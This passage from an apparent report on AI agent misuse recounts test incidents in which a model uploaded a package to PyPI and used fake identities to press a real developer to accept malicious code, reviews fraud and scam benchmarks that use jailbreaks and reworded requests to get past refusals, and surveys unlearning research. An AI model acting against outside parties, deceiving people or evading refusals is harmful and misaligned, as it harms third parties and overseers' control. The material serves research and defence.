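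Anthropic also replayed parts of the session with changes. When it gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays, the same as without the stronger evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from uploading the package.

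In another replay, the researchers asked the model why it was going ahead if there was even a small chance that PyPI was real. It answered that registering a throwaway account wasn't itself the harmful act. That is a reasonable description of account creation on its own, which is why a model trained to avoid harmful acts may still take the ordinary steps that lead to one.

A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked best when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between. To test whether an agent obeys a rule against opening accounts, a tester should therefore state the rule early in a long task, as a real customer would, rather than right before the sign-up page.

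A similar case soon followed when AISI tested Mythos 5 after deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the cyber classifiers. The model created fake identities, meant to look like several people who agreed with each other, to press a real volunteer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to accept malicious code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model told the volunteer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

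According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Not all of them involved an account.

That rate applies to a hard hacking task with the safeguards off. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. In most of those transcripts, the model had no reason to open accounts and no internet connection, so they don't give a rate for ordinary use either.

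Newer models behave better in some tests and worse in others. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in comparable ways about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September 2026 that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out software supply-chain attacks, like Mythos 5's on PyPI, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had done much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test of unprompted harm in computer use, so a good score on one propensity test evidently doesn't carry over to every setting.

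A developer can test for this behaviour by giving the agent an ordinary task on a closed network of mock sites, such as finding a price that one site shows only to registered customers. The task doesn't mention accounts. The developer records whether the agent reports the obstacle, asks permission, registers in the user's name or registers under a made-up identity. Running the same task with an explicit instruction to register shows whether an agent that didn't do so the first time was unable to open the account or chose not to.

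## Measuring fraud steps

A fraud test has to record how often the agent agrees to a request and how often it succeeds once it has agreed. The product of these two rates is roughly the share of requests that end in harm. Many benchmarks report this product first, as the harm score. A low harm score can mean that the agent is unwilling or that it is bad at the task.

### Agreeing and succeeding

Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests to file a false refund claim. One agrees to 10 and completes 9. The other agrees to 90 and also completes 9. Both have a harm score of 9%. But if an abuser finds wording that gets past the refusals, the first agent could file about 90 false claims and the second only about 10. The second agent would also file more false claims if its ordinary skills improved.

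*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for harmful agent tasks, lets testers see this difference. It gives agents 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud. The tasks need between two and eight tools, such as web search and email, and all the tools are imitations, so no message reaches anyone. Agents can earn partial credit, and the scoring relies mostly on fixed checks. Every task also has a harmless version on the same topic. In one fraud task, the agent is told to order a forged passport, and in the harmless version it is told to report a lost passport to a consulate.

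The table shows results from *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University.

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Score on harmful tasks it didn't refuse | Score on harmless twins it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 7% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 12% | 92% | 80% |
| o1 | 76% | 14% | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 61% | 71% | 74% |

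The leaderboard ranks Llama as the safest model, but Claude refused more often. Llama came first because it usually failed at the tasks it agreed to do, and its low score on the harmless versions shows that it was bad at these tasks in general. That score may still understate its skill, because Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 models often failed to write tool requests in the required format, which better elicitation might have fixed.

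The result for o1 is harder to interpret because it did well on the harmless versions of the tasks but much worse on the harmful ones that it didn't refuse. The harmful versions may have been more difficult, or o1 may have held back without openly refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this when it sent a respectful message instead of the insulting one the task called for.

When a model refuses most tasks, its success rate is also based on only the few it attempts. The published refusal rates are consistent with a set of 176 tasks, of which Claude would have agreed to 21, probably the less blatant ones.

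The harmless twins help measure a model's ability because it attempts nearly all of them. In the original experiments, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85% to 17% and raised its harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, it scored 82%, the same as on the harmless twins. For GPT-4o, the two scores were 84% and 90%. Testers can therefore get a fair estimate of how well a model could assist fraud by giving it harmless tasks with similar steps.

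### Benchmarks on working computers

Tasks are easier with imitation tools than on a real computer. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 150 tasks built on OSWorld's desktop environment. They cover deliberate misuse, instructions that an attacker plants in what the agent reads, and harm that the agent causes by itself. All the models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to comply with many of the misuse requests.

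An AI judge graded the OS-Harm runs. Its agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.79 for whether the agent behaved safely. A gap of a few points between two agents' scores could therefore come from grading errors.

CUAHarm instead uses a program to check whether the harmful effect occurred, such as whether a firewall is off. Half of its 104 tasks involve doing something harmful on a computer, and half are malicious requests of the kind people usually make to chatbots. The computer tasks are closer to sabotage and data theft than to fraud, but they give the clearest comparison between interfaces because each model tried the same 52 tasks both by typing commands and by using the mouse and keyboard on a graphical screen.

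| Model | Refused, command line | Succeeded, command line | Refused, graphical | Succeeded, graphical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 58% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 42% | 60% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 52% | 62% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 60% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 54% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 85% | 2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 90% | 0% | 88% |

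More capable models did more harm only when their refusal rates didn't rise enough to offset their greater skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never refused and did more harm than its predecessor in both interfaces. At the command line, GPT-5 did less harm than GPT-4o because it refused about twice as often. But GPT-5 succeeded at about 96% of the tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 81% for GPT-4o, an increase that a harm score alone wouldn't show.

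All the models did worse in the graphical interface, mostly because they lacked skill, not because they refused more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly closed the gap by 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero, but its predecessor scored 54%, so a problem with the test set-up is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of ability.

A model's willingness to assist misuse may also depend on the interface. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use settings, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In the Opus 4.6 system card, which The Decoder quotes, Anthropic wrote that some kinds of misuse were rare or absent in text-only conversations, and concluded that its usual training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning graphical interfaces. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious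 coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but that comparison doesn't show whether the gap between conversation and computer use has closed. Developers should therefore measure refusals in the interface their customers will use.

### Fraud on real phones

The newest benchmark of this kind, from *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), runs on real phones. The team, at Fudan University, based the tasks on Chinese regulations and published cases of people breaking them. Five agents each tried 50 tasks in ordinary commercial apps. A person had to approve every action and was supposed to stop the final harmful one, such as pressing "send". A task stopped at that point still counted as a success for the agent.

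| Model | Refused | Succeeded | Succeeded when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% | 48 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% | 43 of 43 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20% | 78% | 39 of 40 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 78% | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% | 3 of 12 |

Gemini finished every task it didn't refuse, so only its refusals prevented harm in this test. GPT-5.4 failed 9 of the 12 tasks it didn't refuse. Lack of skill is a hard explanation to accept, since GUI-Owl, a much smaller model, completed 39 of 50. GPT-5.4 may have held back without using the phrases that the researchers counted as refusals.

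GPT-5.4 refused only 38% of a larger set of tasks when it saw just the instruction and the phone's home screen, and Gemini refused 4%. Both refused more often when they could work through a task and reach the harmful part, so a test that stops after the first reply can make a model look more willing to do harmful tasks than it is.

Gemini refused 1.4% of fraud tasks in its first reply, compared with 7.2% of harassment tasks. An insult is visible in the instruction, but many fraud tasks consist of ordinary actions such as sending a message or posting contact details. Because these actions are ordinary, they are also easy to carry out. In a separate test, agents predicted each next action from saved screens. Almost every agent had a higher success rate on fraud than on any other category, with Gemini at 52% and GUI-Owl at 68%, though these figures are based on a couple of dozen tasks at most.

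The saved-screen test was also much too strict a measure of skill, because it accepted only one recorded route through each task. Gemini scored 40% on it overall, compared with 86% on real phones.

GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task, while the researchers took 78 seconds by hand. GUI-Owl runs on an ordinary graphics card, so an abuser would pay almost nothing per attempt. Sun and colleagues put Gemini's cost at 21.5 cents per task, or 25 cents per success. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes every task takes 30 steps, the maximum allowed.

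The title refers to a run outside the main comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history and an online doctor wrote a prescription based on it. This was a single run, but it shows an agent lying to a person as one step of an otherwise routine purchase.

### Running a whole scam

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the practical side of a phone scam. The researchers connected GPT-4o's voice mode to a web browser and used a jailbreak to stop it refusing. The agent talked to a researcher who played a gullible victim, and it had to reach the scam's end state, such as a completed transfer, on a real website. It tried five scams five times each.

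The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36%. It did best at getting into an email account (60%) and worst at a gift card scam and a bank transfer that took 26 actions (20% each). For many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing a name or password, while the bank's complicated website caused others. Better speech recognition and web browsing would fix these failures, and developers improve both skills for honest customers.

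Fang and colleagues reported an average cost of under $0.75 per successful scam, which excludes spending on failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the average would rise to about $1.80 per success, and the cost of the bank transfer would rise from $2.51 to about $12.50. These costs are all small compared with what a victim could lose.

Because the victim was always willing, the experiment measured the agent's actions but not its ability to persuade. Later studies focused on the conversation. In *ScamAgents* (2025), language models worked through simulated calls with four goals each, and LLaMA3-70B completed all four without refusing in 74% of its calls. The study's "partial success" category is less useful because it combines calls where the model refused partway with calls where it skipped a step. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and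 Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which a human fraudster instead asks a model for help one stage at a time. A model might agree to each stage separately even if it would refuse the whole plan.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tests the most recent models on a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller without any jailbreak. Each model also played the buyer, in four versions from trusting to guarded, for a total of 120 conversations per model.

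| Seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
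| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Opus refused only slightly more often than GPT-6.1 but took money from far fewer buyers. It usually stayed in the conversation and let the buyer pay on delivery, and in half of those cases it openly declined to follow the script. Because refusal rates don't capture this difference, Squire recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money.

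Squire also counts it as safety behaviour that Sonnet and GPT-6.1 accepted payment on delivery from guarded buyers. This is doubtful, because both models took advance payment from most of the other buyers and gave the guarded ones no sign that anything was wrong. They may have tried and failed to persuade the guarded buyers to pay in advance, in which case a model equally willing to commit fraud but better at negotiating would have got the money.

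Another weakness of the 61% figure is that the seller's instructions never said the furniture wouldn't arrive. They told the seller to collect a delivery fee in advance and to discourage pickup. Charging for delivery is legal, and nothing in the instructions contradicted a model that reasoned "I do intend to deliver". Sellers did identify a likely scam in their reasoning or messages in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of these. Where sellers didn't identify one, agreeing to play the seller wasn't clearly agreeing to commit fraud. The ambiguity is realistic, though, since a fraudster has no reason to tell the agent the truth.

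Running both the buyer and seller models cost about 2.5 cents for each advance fee paid, which was $35 or $70. With four of the cheaper models, it cost less than half a cent. But the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so these aren't costs per human victim. Guarded buyers, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller complied. Several sellers persuaded them by inventing an identity. Unlike a person, these buyers had no way to check it outside the chat.

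### Persuading real people

A trial with human participants gives better evidence of persuasion. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which a fraudster builds a relationship over weeks before proposing a false investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%).

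The study had so few volunteers that the size of the gap is uncertain. Whether the gap could be due to chance depends partly on how many people agreed to both requests. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. Participants did report more trust in the AI partner, and they sent it most of their messages.

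The agent combined a general model with software that Gressel and colleagues wrote to manage its memory and make its messages look human. The model's ability to hold a friendly conversation came from general training, while the disguise came from the added software. Testing the complete agent measures what the two can do together, which a test of a plain chatbot would have missed, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

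### hCaptcha's test of browser agents

Commercial agents come with their own software and safeguards, so they need testing as complete products. In October 2025, hCaptcha gave five of them 20 abuse scenarios, including opening multiple accounts, testing stolen card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports these results:

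| Agent | Scenarios counted | Completed | Refused to the end | Needed one or more retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude computer use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini computer use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

The agents completed 81 of 89 scenarios and refused only two, but hCaptcha counted a refusal only if the agent still refused after testers reworded the request and then tried a basic jailbreak. Testers had to retry in 15 cases, so the agents initially refused about a fifth of the requests. That initial rate is relevant to someone who asks once, while the final count of two is relevant to a determined abuser.

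hCaptcha's scoring can show that a persistent tester got an agent to complete a task, but not how reliably the agent would do it again. It also has no harmless twins, so it can't separate lack of skill from lack of opportunity. The categories are unclear too: hCaptcha says Claude completed all 18 scenarios but also lists three in which a missing feature prevented completion. hCaptcha sells a service that detects browser agents and promotes it at the end of the report, so it benefits from alarming results.

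Comet's results also show that willingness depends heavily on the setting. It completed 15 of these abuse scenarios, but in *Broken Gates* it refused to submit ordinary login forms on the researchers' own websites.

### What criminals hand to AI

Laboratory tests show how agents could help fraudsters, but fraudsters may prioritize other uses. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to send scam messages. In the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, everyone described using ChatGPT in their daily work.

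| Part of the scam | What insiders described |
|---|---|
| Translating, polishing and drafting messages | Routine use of ChatGPT, with a worker copying and pasting |
| Appearing in short video calls | Routine use of face-swapping software |
| Writing first messages and handling several chats at once | Early trials of automation |
| Building trust over weeks | Human workers, with AI help |
| Getting the victim to invest | Senior human staff |
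| Obtaining profiles and false investment websites | Bought, or built by the group's own technicians |
| Laundering the money | Human specialists |

The routine work criminals do with ChatGPT, such as translation and polite writing, requires neither a computer-use agent nor a model modified for crime. Honest users need these skills too. Criminals also use special tools, such as face-swapping software and fake investment websites, which they could keep using whatever a developer did to an agent's weights.

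In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, so automating those conversations could replace most of the labour. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than a model. Squire's figures suggest that forced labour may no longer be cheaper for short scams, though a conversation that lasts weeks uses far more text. Groups kept the final stage for their most skilled people because one mistake there could waste weeks of work.

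These interviews cover one type of fraud in one region and end in 2025, before the strongest current agents existed. No interviewee reported an agent running a scam from start to finish. A fraudster who wants one refund or one delivery fee has less to lose from a mistake than a group that has spent weeks on a victim, so full automation is more likely to begin with small, repetitive frauds.

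## Removing a skill from the model

The most direct way to stop an agent from using a skill is to make sure the model doesn't have it. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the skill, confine the skill to a part of the network and delete that part, or train the finished model to lose it. Nearly all the experiments remove knowledge, such as facts about viruses, rather than skill at operating a computer, so they are indirect evidence about removing the ability to solve CAPTCHAs or create false accounts.

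### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject that is left out of its training data. The subject was biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", and about 92% of documents contained too few to be flagged. A small classifier could then readmit harmless documents from the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

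Filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The larger drawback is that developers have to filter before training the model, so O'Brien and colleagues trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers measured what the models knew using the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the hardest format, which hid the choices from the models, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

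The filtered models also resisted relearning, in which a little further training restores a removed skill. The usual methods of suppressing knowledge in a finished model fail within a few hundred steps of such training, whereas the filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing biology.

This resistance is less impressive when measured in money rather than training steps, since the whole relearning run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good text to train on, because building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. CAPTCHA solving has no such protection, because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles, as the ReCAP experiment showed.

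Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this and worked best when combined with filtering. But no defence they tried withstood further training combined with a passage containing the answer.

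O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Most agent skills fit neither description. A model learns to read forms from millions of pages, not from a small group of documents. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar point about edge detection, the ability to see where shapes begin and end, which may come from so many examples that nobody could identify which to leave out. An agent needs edge detection both to solve a slider CAPTCHA and to find a button.

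More precise filters reduce the collateral loss but don't solve this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens gave a better trade-off than dropping whole documents, and that it worked better as models grew. But its classifier picked out tokens related to a subject, while an ideal filter would pick out tokens that improve a dangerous capability. In biology, those are many of the same tokens. For refund fraud, a filter that removed everything related to refunds would mostly remove consumer advice.

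### Confining a skill to parts the developer can delete

Filters also make mistakes. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. They tested a method that tolerates missing labels. It develops gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024. In normal training, each example can adjust every weight in the network, and the gradient is the calculation that determines by how much. Selective gradient masking, the newer version, reserves a few of the network's components for the unwanted subject and treats examples differently according to their labels:

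- Examples labelled as the unwanted subject adjust only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as safe train the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled examples train the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject could teach it to the rest of the network, so that deleting the reserved weights would not fully remove it. In practice, these examples mostly adjusted the reserved weights, which had already specialised in the subject. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as a normal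 model would learn from about one million tokens. In larger models, less knowledge of Spanish reached the rest of the network, though the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they filtered the training data, leaving out either the biology articles alone or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU, a well-known method for removing knowledge from a trained model. The table shows how much further training each model needed to match an unfiltered model on biology.

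| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Gradient masking took seven times as long to undo as RMU but no longer than strict filtering. It left the model with less knowledge of biology but more of medicine and chemistry than strict filtering did. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't do the tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability. They expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

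### Unlearning in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model and can't afford to start again. Unlearning then means training it further with two aims, which most methods combine in one formula:

**total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss**

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. The forgetting loss is small when the model does badly on a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted skill. The retaining loss is small when the model still behaves as before on a retain set of ordinary examples. The developer chooses λ, and a high value protects the model's other abilities but may leave the unwanted skill in place.

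Methods differ mainly in how they define forgetting. Some train the model to make wrong predictions on the forget set, and others train it to treat every answer as equally likely. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, instead disrupts the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The team that built WMDP published it in 2024. Based on the descriptions in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it works like this:

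1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and chooses a layer to disrupt.
2. The developer picks a random direction **u** and a size *c*. Together they give a meaningless target, *c***u**, which stays the same throughout.
3. The model reads a text from the forget set. The forgetting loss is the squared distance between its activations at the chosen layer and *c***u**, so training pushes those activations towards the meaningless target.
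4. The model and the frozen copy both read a text from the retain set. The retaining loss is the squared distance between their activations, so training keeps the model close to its original state on ordinary text.
5. The developer repeats the last two steps over many texts.

Later layers then receive noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up, and a nearly normal signal otherwise.

RMU can damage knowledge close to its target while barely lowering a model's average score. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, originally answered 44.0% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly and 58.1% of MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, according to *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026). *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists 28.2% and 57.1% after RMU. But on MMLU's ordinary virology questions, the unlearned model scored 25.9%, about the same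 as guessing. An agent that had lost the ability to solve CAPTCHAs might similarly keep its average score on office tasks but fail at the few that resemble CAPTCHAs.

Some newer methods come slightly closer to chance on the same cybersecurity questions. The best combination in *Contrastive Representation Shaping* lowered Zephyr's score to 26.0%. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a fall from 43.1% to 26.5%, with less than one point lost on MMLU. That method redirects activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The method in *SHRED* (2026) needs no retain set, but it lowered the cybersecurity score by only three to five points, and applying it more strongly made the MMLU score collapse.

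All these scores come from multiple-choice questions. Even *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), a paper on "selective capability unlearning", uses them as its main measure of forgetting. A model that can no longer answer such questions about software flaws may still be able to find a flaw by running a program and watching it crash.

RMU also probably doesn't remove much knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite evidence that much of its effect comes from noise it adds when it detects a harmful subject, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. That would explain why 50 steps were enough to restore biology. They also report that models can relearn hazardous knowledge from a little harmless, unrelated training, so even a company that never releases its weights may restore the skill the next time it trains the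 agent on office work. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the results of adversarial tests "consistently negative" and concludes that nobody can yet certify that a deployed model has lost the knowledge.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why a model's outputs are weak evidence that a skill has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs. When both models were later trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, so its weights had kept something that its outputs no longer showed. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same oracle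 learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

Distillation may remove a skill that unlearning only hides. It means training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee and colleagues first unlearned a skill in the usual way and then distilled the result into a fresh network. The student learned the abilities that the unlearned model displayed but little of the hidden skill. In some tests, it relearned that skill almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

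Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version that only damages the old one:

**damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise**

The network is unchanged when α is 0, and it is a new random network when α and β are both 1. Between these settings, the student needs less training than a random network would to recover its ordinary abilities, but it also relearns the unwanted skill faster. At the strongest settings, the method made the skill as hard to relearn as retraining on filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgement about every document.

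The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning of the WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A large developer could use far more. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so the only extra step for them would be the unlearning beforehand.

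Nobody has shown that distillation can remove a skill from a computer-use agent. It seems promising for rare skills, because a student model that imitates an agent on spreadsheets and travel bookings would get little practice at CAPTCHAs. But the student would still get plenty of practice at filling in forms, so it is hard to see how distillation could remove that skill.

### When the agent can get the skill elsewhere

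An agent with search tools can look up knowledge that unlearning has removed. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), researchers used unlearning to remove chosen knowledge from a model and then gave it search tools. With the tools, the model scored nearly as well on the forgotten material as an agent that had never undergone unlearning. The researchers propose a second stage of training that penalises the agent for looking up this material, which changes the agent's propensity more than its capability.

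An agent's own records can also restore a skill that was removed from the model. According to *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), persistent memory helped agents keep the abilities they were supposed to keep, but it also restored access to what they were supposed to lose. *OBLIVION* (2026) extends the problem from facts to procedures. A saved helper program, note or log of an earlier task can be enough for a deployed agent to rebuild a procedure that its operator has withdrawn. For example, removing the skill of copying websites from an agent's weights won't delete a working script that the agent saved earlier.

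An agent that lacks a specialised skill can get someone else to do the work, just as it can look up an answer it doesn't know. GPT-4 did this in 2023 when it enlisted a human to get past a CAPTCHA. A developer can only claim to have removed a skill from the agent if it has also checked the agent's tools, memory and saved files.

### The argument from shared parts

Barez and colleagues consider unlearning promising but argue that it can't be a complete solution for controlling what a model can do. Their examples come from chemistry and cybersecurity, but the reasoning applies at least as well to agents:

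1. A fact may be stored in a fairly small part of a network. A capability comes from many pieces of knowledge and skill working together, so it is spread more widely.
2. The pieces can each be harmless, and honest work may depend on them.
3. A model that keeps the pieces may put them together again. For example, it could rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts.
4. Different capabilities share weights, so changing those weights to remove one capability can damage others.

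If all this is true, a developer who removes too little leaves the capability recoverable, and one who removes enough harms legitimate users.

Agent misuse is clearly made up mostly of harmless pieces. Ten of the 17 steps in the three activities broken down earlier need only ordinary skills. There is also good evidence that models reassemble capabilities, since Claude Opus 5 became good at cyberattacks even though Anthropic had left cyber tasks out of its training.

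The claim that capabilities are too widely spread to separate is weaker. Lee and colleagues trained small models on all four operations of arithmetic, then made them unlearn multiplication and division. Those two operations share digits, symbols and word problems with addition and subtraction, yet the best method left accuracy at 1.3% on the unwanted operations and 80% on the others. The skill came back quickly with further training, but much more slowly if the model had been distilled after unlearning. The selective removal of Spanish is weaker evidence, because Spanish has its own words, whereas an agent uses the same buttons for abusive and honest work.

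In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) separated skills in existing models without any training. They found that neurons behave differently when a model does mathematics, writes Python or reads a particular language. One of their methods uses these differences to detect the chosen skill and make the model abstain. For most of the skills they tried, models lost more than 80% of their original performance on the target skill but less than 10% on other skills and general knowledge. Since Python and mathematics are broad skills with a lot in common, this is evidence against the idea that skills are too entangled to separate. But a model that abstains still has the skill, so the method works more like a filter inside the model than like removal.

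The argument also assumes that a developer has to remove the whole capability, when removing one step that an abuser can't replace would be enough. For sign-ups, that step is probably solving the CAPTCHA, although some services sell CAPTCHA solutions. Scraping a simple public page has no such step, so the argument holds in that case.

Barez and colleagues also object that a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them. Similarly, an agent that doesn't recognise a CAPTCHA can't hand it back to the user, and one that knows nothing about fraud may fall for a phishing email. A developer should therefore try to remove the ability to carry out a step while keeping the ability to recognise it.

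### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic experimented with reducing cyberattack skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, the only known attempt of this kind on a leading commercial agent. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, whose title quotes the company's description of this work, gives the model's release date as 16 April 2026. Anthropic didn't explain the method, so outsiders can't tell whether it filtered data, made the model unlearn the skills or did something else.

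The table compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and two other Claude models, all without the separate filters that block cyber requests. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Opus 4.7 two red bars*, a blog post on the launch results, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card. The other figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8.

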